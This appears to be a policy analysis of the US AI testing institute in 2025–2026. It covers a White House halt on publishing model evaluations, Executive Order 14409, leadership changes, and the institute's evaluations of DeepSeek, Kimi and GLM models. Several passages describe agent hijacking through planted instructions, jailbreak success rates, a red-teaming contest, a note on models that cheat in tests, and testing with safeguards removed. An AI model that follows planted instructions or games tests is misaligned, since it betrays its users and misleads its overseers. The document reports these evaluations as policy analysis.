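Neutrality is a good reason to change wording but a poor reason to drop research topics. An administration that dislikes the phrase "responsible AI" can replace it without much harm. But comparing a system's error rates across groups doesn't commit anyone to a view about diversity policy. The comparison might show that the system treats men and women equally, or that it is worse for white applicants. NIST no longer asks for this work, which makes it harder to learn about unfairness to any group, including those the administration says it wants to protect.

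Critics have not shown that the new wording has made any AI system less fair. NIST's guidance is voluntary, universities can study discrimination without it, and the consortium produced little public work under either president. The harm critics predict would also be hard to detect, because it would consist mostly of tests not being run.

NIST could have answered much of the criticism by adding political bias to its list of skills and keeping fairness on it. A lab can use much the same design to test whether a chatbot treats conservatives and progressives alike and whether a loan program treats men and women alike.

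## The 2026 order to stop publishing model evaluations

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order doesn't mention the institute's publications, and nobody has released a written instruction. Five months later, the institute still had not resumed publishing evaluations and had no permanent director, and its officials were reportedly answering to the White House. Officials had good security reasons to keep some findings secret, but those reasons don't explain why they stopped the publication of all evaluations.

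### An announcement that lasted three days

On 5 May 2026 the institute announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public. Developers often provided versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its protections. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been updated and remained in force.

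The institute took the announcement down that Friday, 8 May, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). Reuters found an error message in its place the following Monday (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Washington Post, which Uren cites, attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

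Taking the page down can't have protected much, since journalists had already reported the agreements and the text gave no test results. The page's most sensitive detail was probably that the institute received models without their usual safeguards, because such models would be especially useful to a thief. Officials could have deleted that sentence and left the rest.

The announcement also came during a dispute over who should test AI models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reported that the administration was split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role. An anonymous source quoted there called the dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises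 the president on cybersecurity, had proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Anyone who wanted that centre had reason to dislike an announcement that three more companies had signed up with Commerce, though this is an inference from the timing and no named official has confirmed it.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary testing would turn into a licensing system.

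Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The maximum period of early government access to a model fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary was added to the officials to be consulted, though Commerce's role was still only advisory.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The departments are:

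- the Treasury
- the Department of Defense, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codebreaking and electronic spying
- the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA

They have to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, along with several White House officials. The order doesn't name the institute.

The order doesn't describe the benchmark's tasks, but the agencies might, for example, give a model 200 hacking problems, such as breaking into a copy of a hospital's network, and set the threshold at 120 correct solutions. A model that solved 130 would become a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", perhaps a power company looking for security holes in its own systems. The public might not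 learn the score or the threshold.

There are sound technical reasons to keep the 200 problems secret. A developer who had seen them could train a model to solve them, which would make the score meaningless, and some of the problems might depend on real software flaws that nobody has fixed. Neither reason requires the agencies to hide the overall results.

The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting Cairncross, as well as the president's science adviser, CISA's director and Department of Defense officials. Commerce is not on this shorter list.

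The order is less clear about who decides what to share. It directs the three departments to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That could mean the decision about sharing, the threshold, or both. The threshold is the more natural reading, because the order has just directed the departments to "determine the threshold". If so, the three departments decide together what to share. On any reading, Commerce has no authority over what is shared, and the order does not provide for telling the public anything.

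The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while the institute also tests whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The order neither classifies that work nor forbids the institute to publish it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said in July that the order left it unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources. The agencies in charge may need help. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump, and argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks in general.

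### The halt, and what is known about it

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the order was being implemented. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The institute was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

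All the public evidence for the instruction, for Cairncross's part in it and for its connection with the order comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. The White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Outsiders don't know whether anyone wrote the instruction down, whether it allows exceptions or what would end it.

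There is better evidence that the institute stopped publishing evaluations. In November the Associated Press reported the halt as fact in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, and added that Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August. The story's claim that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, because the institute continued to issue guidance. NIST also launched a new platform for evaluating AI in July, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The halt seems to apply to the institute's findings about particular models.

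The halt also seems to be still in force. Nothing since the Associated Press story of 8 November suggests that officials have lifted it. This is hard to reconcile with the original description of it as a pause. The last deadlines in the order that called for the testing framework fell on 1 August, and the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. Officials could reply that the work is never finished, because the order tells agencies to "maintain" the classified benchmark as well as develop it, but then the pause would have no end either.

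### A testing framework that only companies have seen

The order's testing plan combines the benchmark, which measures a model, with the framework, which sets the terms on which developers hand the model over. Under the order, these terms include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider leaks. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says its testing provisions don't authorise compulsory licensing.

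The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day its staff went through the framework with companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, unnamed sources told Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini describes the text as a "current draft" and says it was unclear whether it was finished, so the White House may still have expected the text to change when it announced that the framework was final.

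Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not intend to publish the AI testing framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). CBS News found on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The Information reported that Cairncross's office later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

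The order requires the benchmark to be classified. It doesn't require the framework to be classified or, as Axios notes, published. A company that wasn't invited can't tell whether its next model would qualify for testing or what would happen to the model's code once the government had it. Allied governments don't know whether they could become trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

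Security concerns would justify redacting only a few parts of the framework. The best argument for secrecy is that the document might reveal the threshold or how the government guards the models it receives. Ordinary intellectual property terms would not help a hacker, and a voluntary rule works better if companies can read it.

### The security case for silence

The security officials' main example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Next Web reports that it found more than 10,000 "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first limited it to about 40 organisations, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, should evaluate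 models like this before release. The NSA was already testing Mythos, according to several unnamed people cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

A careless report on such a model could do real damage. It might describe a flaw that a hospital hasn't fixed yet, or quote the wording that got a model to ignore its safeguards. Criminals could use even a good overall score to decide which model is worth stealing.

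Events in the same week as the Journal's story show how seriously officials took this kind of information. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The Brennan Center reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, apparently because another company had warned of a loophole in the limits on finding software flaws. If one loophole could lead to such an order, officials had reason to worry about a government report that listed several.

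Budd (2026) accepted much of this argument but still wanted the institute to publish. In a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, the Republican senator from North Carolina praised the NSA's expertise and acknowledged that foreign states might steal or sabotage American technology. He asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible", which leaves room for cuts. His two main reasons were that published findings help outside researchers and the companies that build benchmarks, and that the institute's reports on Chinese models had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek.

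Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who is in charge of the institute, only got a copy, so Budd evidently thought the White House had the power to end the halt.

Others questioned whether intelligence agencies should do the work alone. Uren wanted them involved but pointed out that the NSA isn't the obvious source of expertise on biological and chemical weapons. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he wanted Commerce to have a role too. Both positions are compatible with the NSA testing models in secret and the institute publishing reports.

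Withholding evaluations also hurts defenders. A hospital choosing an AI assistant can't hire the NSA to test it, so without a public evaluation it has to rely largely on what the sellers say about their own products. In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News reports that the administration hadn't said how it would check on them. Public test results would have been one way to do so.

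### Which parts of an evaluation are sensitive?

An evaluation contains different kinds of information, and much of the disagreement goes away if they are considered separately. The table shows one way to sort them, which is an interpretation because officials have published no criteria.

| Part of an evaluation | Could it help an attacker? | A response short of withholding the report |
|---|---|---|
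| Name of a released model and date of the test | Hardly | Publish |
| Statistical method and margin of error | No | Publish |
| Overall score for a released model | A little, by showing which model is most useful | Publish, if necessary as a range |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Yes, by showing thieves where to look | Publish after the model's release |
| Results with safeguards removed | Somewhat, by showing what a stolen copy could do | Publish a general conclusion |
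| Test problems | Yes, if they use real flaws | Keep secret, apart from a few retired examples |
| Wording that defeats a safeguard | Yes | Tell the developer and describe only the type of attack |
| An unfixed flaw in someone's software | Yes, directly | Tell the owner and publish after the repair |

Publishing an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is relatively safe, because attackers can download the model and test it themselves. Revealing its weaknesses carries some risk for companies that already use it, but those companies also most need to know about them. Evaluations of an unreleased American model without its safeguards are among the riskiest to publish, and few people would want the institute to release everything it learned from them.

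Security officials reasonably object to publishing reports with cuts because harmless facts can become useful in combination. If the institute published the same score for every version of a model, criminals could learn from a sudden jump when to upgrade. Someone therefore has to check each report against the earlier ones, and few people can do that. This could justify stopping for a few weeks to set up a procedure, but it only weakly justifies stopping for five months, especially since the most alarming fact about Mythos, that it was very good at finding flaws, had been in the newspapers since the spring.

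The halt also changed less than it might seem, because the institute had never had to tell the public much about its work with American developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the institute's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Ending the halt completely would let the institute publish again, but wouldn't require it to publish all of its 40-odd evaluations.

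### Security review, political review or a contest between offices

The officials who ordered the halt apparently stopped the reports as a class, including ones that nobody had written yet. Security worries may well have prompted the decision, but it wasn't a security review, in which someone reads a document and removes what is dangerous.

There is less evidence of political review. No source, named or unnamed, has said that the order had a political motive, and none of the published accounts mentions a finding that clashed with Trump's policies. The institute's reports on DeepSeek suited an administration that wanted to show that America was ahead of China. A political motive is still easy to imagine. A report that an American model could help someone make a biological weapon would have strengthened the case for regulation, which Trump opposed. A critical report could also have hurt an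 American company.

Competition between offices would explain more of the details. Cairncross's office proposed a rival testing centre in the spring, and in June he was reportedly among those who told the institute to stop publishing. Some officials complained to the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. An office that can't publish its reports loses much of its public reputation and becomes easier to replace.

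The contest had more than two sides. The Journal described the order as a win for both Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but nine days later Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a deepening clash between them. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and some allies in the White House thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. These accounts also come from unnamed sources, and people who leak stories about a power struggle usually want one side to win. If most of the Journal's sources worked at Commerce, they had an interest in making the halt look like a power grab.

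Cairncross could sincerely believe both that public reports were dangerous and that security officials should run the testing. On the present evidence, the most likely explanation is that fear of models like Mythos gave officials a reason to stop some reports, and that the contest over who would run the testing helps explain why they stopped all of them.

Officials' next steps should make the reason for the order clearer. Letting the institute publish again after a security check on each report would support the security explanation. If the NSA or a new centre began to publish its own evaluations while the institute stayed silent, the contest between agencies would look more important. A series of reports that criticised only Chinese models would suggest political selection, although the institute could defend that choice by saying that it has no confidentiality agreements with Chinese developers.

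### Control through appointments

Officials can also influence what an agency publishes by choosing who runs it. The institute had trouble keeping a director well before the halt.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him within days. Accounts differ. Axios cited reports that Burns was pushed out after four days on the job, and the Associated Press wrote that he was hired and then fired. Mitchell, citing unnamed sources, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

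Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. The company, Burns's former employer, was in a bitter dispute with the Department of Defense, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Punishing a scientist for that dispute would be a bad way to choose the head of a testing agency. But Burns's ties also raised a legitimate concern, because Burns would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models and its competitors'. The department could have addressed this by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic, though that would have been awkward because the company made one of the models that most worried officials.

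Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, six weeks after the Journal's story about the halt. Collins (2026) notes in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that no reason was given, and there is no evidence that Fall left in protest. The department told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it expected to name a successor in the coming weeks, but it had not named one when the Associated Press published its story sixteen weeks later.

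Arvind Raman, who became acting director, had been sworn in as head of NIST only on 30 June. Raman had to learn to run a large agency while also running the institute, for which several powerful officials had their own plans. A permanent director would have had more time to argue for publishing, but might not have succeeded, since Fall was in office when the halt began.

### Closer to the White House

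In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters cited The Information, a technology news site, whose source was a White House official. The official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

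A senior Commerce official gave The Information a friendlier account, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier. That would have been around April, before the removed announcement and the halt. If this is right, Commerce had offered the White House a share of control and was not simply defending its institute against outsiders. But the official had a reason to present a loss of control as Lutnick's own idea.

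The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that the story doesn't name. It isn't clear whether this was the October plan in practice or something separate. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

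An informal reporting line can greatly affect what gets published while leaving little evidence. Raman still formally approves the institute's reports, but a scientist with a finished evaluation might first mention it to a White House official. If the official says the timing is bad, the scientist may never submit it.

Some people think the institute would benefit from being closer to the president. ABC News relays the view that this could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The institute could use both. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its findings might also have more effect. If testers discovered that a model could help someone attack the electricity grid, telling the right official that afternoon would matter far more than publishing a report three months later.

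Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the institute's decisions, or that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would make policy in the public interest.

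Supporters of the move want officials to listen to the institute, while critics are concerned about whether the public can trust it. The institute could gain influence inside the government but lose credibility outside it. If a White House office gave a company a good evaluation, for example, customers might suspect a favour. Publishing the methods and most of the results would reduce that suspicion because outsiders could check the work, so the halt on publication makes the closer relationship harder to defend.

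Although the institute was now closer to the White House, by early November it still had neither a permanent director nor permission to publish its evaluations. In October, Trump had given the intelligence agencies a larger role by putting Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI. Five months earlier, Commerce officials had fought a plan to build a testing centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

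## What the institute published under each administration

The institute kept publishing after the reported halt of June 2026. By the end of November it had released evaluations of three Chinese AI models, a set of security practices and a draft on testing methods. But it seems to have published no separate evaluation of an American model since December 2024, a year and a half before the halt. Press accounts that it had stopped publishing model evaluations are therefore too broad.

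### The record

The table covers documents that the institute published under any of its names, alone or with partners, up to 5 December 2026. An evaluation of several models counts as one document, and so do successive drafts of the same document. The table excludes agreements, such as the March 2026 contract with OpenMined, as well as events, requests for information and documents from other parts of NIST.

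In early December 2026, NIST's news list for the institute lacked at least two documents that NIST had posted elsewhere on its website, so the counts are minimums, especially for the first period. Some dates are approximate because they are based on where the document appears in the list.

| Period | Date | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 20 January 2025 | November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), with Britain | US model |
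| | December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI), with Britain | US model |
| | January 2025 | NIST AI 800-1, second draft, on misuse risk | Security guidance |
| | January 2025 | Post on hijacking AI agents | Testing methods |
| 20 January 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Chinese models |
| | About December 2025 | Post on open questions in AI measurement | Testing methods |
| | December 2025 | Post on models that cheat in tests | Testing methods |
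| | 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Chinese model |
| | 30 January 2026 | NIST AI 800-2, draft, on automated benchmarks | Testing methods |
| | Early 2026 | Follow-up to the post on cheating | Testing methods |
| | Early 2026 | Post and paper on an agent red-teaming contest | Testing methods |
| | Early 2026 | Evaluation practices, with other countries' institutes | Testing methods |
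| | Early 2026 | NIST AI 800-3, on statistics | Testing methods |
| | Early 2026 | NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring AI in use | Workshop report |
| | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| Since 9 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Chinese model |
| | 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with Britain | Chinese model |
| | 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Chinese model |
| | October 2026 | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | Security guidance |
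| | 24 November 2026 | SP 2400-801, draft, on measuring uplift | Testing methods |

Sorted by type, the totals are:

| Type | To 20 January 2025 | To 9 June 2026 | Since 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of US models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing methods | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Security guidance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Workshop reports | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 5 |

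The institute's reports shifted from American to Chinese models with the change of administration, not with the halt. Under Biden, the institute and its British counterpart tested two American models before release and published the results. Under Trump, the institute has published dedicated reports only on Chinese models.

The Trump administration announced this priority in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the institute to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, according to CAISI. There was also more reason to study these models by then, because DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese AI much more popular starting in January 2025.

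NIST doesn't seem to have finished or withdrawn NIST AI 800-1, since the second draft was still on the institute's news list in December 2026. The new draft on uplift may partly overlap with NIST AI 800-1, because one way to judge the risk of misuse is to measure how much a model would help the person misusing it.

### Two evaluations of DeepSeek

In its September 2025 evaluation, the institute compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

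The differences in security were larger. The institute tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards), that DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

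Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the news release that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That claim goes beyond the tests, which covered three models from one company. His overreach doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it gave readers reason to ask whether the department would have announced results that favoured DeepSeek as eagerly.

In its second evaluation, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, but found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the benchmarks, it cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. The institute published the evaluation without a quotation from Lutnick.

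The eight-month figure comes from a method first developed for rating students and exam questions. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. A model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The institute then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

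DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, but both scored 96% on one public mathematics test. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good safeguard against choosing the tests that make a rival look worst.

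Between these two evaluations, the institute tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The institute called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. The score table also shows it beating GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, so the institute's reports on Chinese models are not uniformly negative.

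### Work on testing methods

Much of what the institute published before the halt was about how to test models in general. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of NIST AI 800-2, which advises evaluators on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST AI 800-3 then covered the statistics of evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, NIST AI 800-3 recommends a family of statistical models that can measure uncertainty more precisely than the simpler methods many evaluators use, provided the evaluator specifies the models correctly.

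This guidance makes the institute's own reports easier to check. The report on GLM-5.2, for example, gives margins of error, describes the benchmarks and explains which safeguards were active. An outside researcher could rerun the public tests and compare the scores.

For *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI worked with the security company Gray Swan, the British institute and several AI developers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

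Some models resisted attacks much better than others, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true, so defenders can start with the attacks that beat the most robust models. The post doesn't rank the models by name, so a company choosing between them would need another source.

The contest shows that a persistent attacker can probably hijack American agents too, since the 13 models almost certainly included American ones. A manager who read only the DeepSeek evaluation might conclude instead that American agents are safe from hijacking.

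### Evaluations after the halt

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a week after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it nine days later, compared with a fourteen-week delay for NIST's 2022 encryption report. The cover of the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it was published.

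CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release. It was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, but it answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did and never refused to help develop a working attack on software.

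The report also gives scores for Mythos Preview, an early version of the Anthropic model whose hacking skills had alarmed security officials. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser that already have patches. A model must turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and scores points for each stage it reaches.

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score |
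|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% |

The institute switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the report it published five weeks after the halt measured how well a less restricted Mythos Preview could attack software. Whoever approved the report evidently didn't consider an overall score of this kind too dangerous to release.

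The next evaluation came six days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the company's planned deadline for letting anyone download it. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

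In September the institute assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and found that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding.

These three reports are hard to reconcile with a halt on all evaluations. Officials may have meant the instruction to cover only American models, or made an exception for Chinese ones, which the Action Plan required the institute to write about. They may also have relaxed a broader ban by mid-July. Senator Budd praised the institute's reports on Chinese models in a letter to the White House three weeks before the GLM-5.2 assessment came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter had any effect.

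The missing reports that Congress asked about in August were probably about American models, or about unreleased models the public had never heard of. Even so, the halt can't explain why the institute published no separate evaluation of an American model between January 2025 and June 2026.

### Guidance after the halt

The NSA co-authored the October practices, so the institute could also publish with the intelligence agencies. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents only the access they need, route the agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find and exploit security holes often. They also advise recording "near-misses", in which something could easily have gone wrong but didn't.

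The three agencies marked the document as suitable for unrestricted sharing. In it, they advise developers to work with independent evaluators and to report incidents to the government. The document gives no results for specific models.

Other parts of NIST also released a report on 2 November about the agency's May workshop on AI incidents and, a week later, the draft of its new taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyberattacks.

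The draft that NIST published on 24 November is about uplift. To measure uplift, an evaluator might give 40 people a difficult laboratory task with an AI assistant and another 40 the same task without one. If 12 people in the first group and 8 in the second succeed, the estimated uplift is ten percentage points, from 20% to 30%. The draft can help outsiders run such a study, but it can't replace the results of studies the institute has already done.

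### More than 40 evaluations

In May 2026, NIST announced that the institute had "completed" more than 40 evaluations. By then NIST had published five reports, two on American models and three on Chinese ones. If each report counts as one evaluation, NIST had published fewer than one in eight.

That fraction depends on what NIST meant by an evaluation, which it didn't define. The first DeepSeek report covered seven models, and a chart in the second used results from 35. If testing one model counts as one evaluation, the public may have seen scores from many more of the 40. But NIST said some of the models were still unreleased, and results for those don't seem to have appeared anywhere.

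The unpublished results may still have reached other agencies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an institute-led testing group that includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The article also notes that the administration had not disclosed the details of its agreements with developers.

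### What the reports reveal about American models

Selective publication means releasing some results and withholding others based on what they show or whom they concern. It can mislead readers even when every published number is correct.

Suppose the institute tests five Chinese and five American models and publishes a result only when a Chinese model fails. A model fails if it answers more than half of a set of dangerous requests. The table shows two situations that would look identical to outsiders.

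| Situation | Chinese models that fail | American models that fail | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Three critical reports on Chinese models |
| B | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | The same three reports |

All three reports would have appeared whether A or B was true, so a reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so after reading them. A reader who knows that the institute tested all ten models and published only Chinese failures can work out that the other two Chinese models passed, but still knows nothing about how the American models did.

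Including an American model for comparison helps readers judge that model, but not other American models. In situation B, only one of the five American models passes. The institute could use that model as the comparison in all three reports, and a careless reader would conclude that American models are safe, although the other four had failed.

The institute's actual reports are much better than this. They include good results for Chinese models and detailed scores for several American ones. They show that Mythos Preview is far better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software, which is unflattering from a safety point of view.

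The reports still have large gaps. All the American models in their score tables come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the reports would be little help to a hospital considering a model from Google or xAI. The comparisons can also make a moderate risk look small. The American models answered 8% of malicious requests, or about 80 in every 1,000, which looks very low beside DeepSeek's 94%.

Confidentiality agreements may explain the institute's silence about American developers' unreleased models, but they don't prevent a separate report on an American model that is on sale.

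A government can discuss American models in public without revealing the attacks, as Britain has done. The British AISI wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began.

Companies publish comparisons too. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past those of Anthropic's own Claude models. The result may well be right, but Anthropic sells Claude, and the institute has the staff and access to check it.

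## Rules that already protect government science

NIST policy forbids officials from suppressing findings, the law protects employees who report censorship, and anyone may request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Most of these rules work best when an official has made a decision and recorded it. They are harder to apply to the unpublished 2024 report because, as far as outsiders know, no official ever rejected it.

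### NIST's scientific integrity policy

A scientific integrity policy commits an agency not to suppress or alter findings for political reasons, names an officer to receive complaints, and sets out how to investigate them. NIST adopted its policy in 2013 and reissued it in March 2024. The policy forbids unreasonable delay and requires NIST to ensure that findings are not "suppressed or altered for political purposes".

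The policy defines political interference to include interference by political officials and by anyone "motivated by political considerations". A career manager who held back the 2024 report for fear of the next administration would probably have broken the policy as written, even if no appointee had asked for the delay and nobody had rejected the report.

To file a complaint, a person needs only an honest belief that someone may have broken the policy, and doesn't have to have witnessed a violation. The integrity officer makes a first assessment, and the associate director for laboratory programs normally decides the case. If the complaint concerns the director's office, NIST refers it to the Commerce Department or to an outside organisation.

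Proving the complaint is much harder. An investigator would have to find out who had the manuscript and show, without a fixed deadline to go by, that this person delayed it for political reasons and wasn't just busy. If the complaint succeeds, NIST must correct the scientific record and take administrative action, but the policy does not expressly require it to publish the report.

The policy also leaves room for political control. Appointees may set research priorities, so NIST probably broke no rule when it stopped asking consortium members for expertise in AI fairness. The policy binds only people who work at or for NIST, so it did not cover the White House officials who told the institute in June 2026 to stop publishing evaluations, though it did cover any NIST manager who carried out the instruction.

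### What the May 2025 order changed

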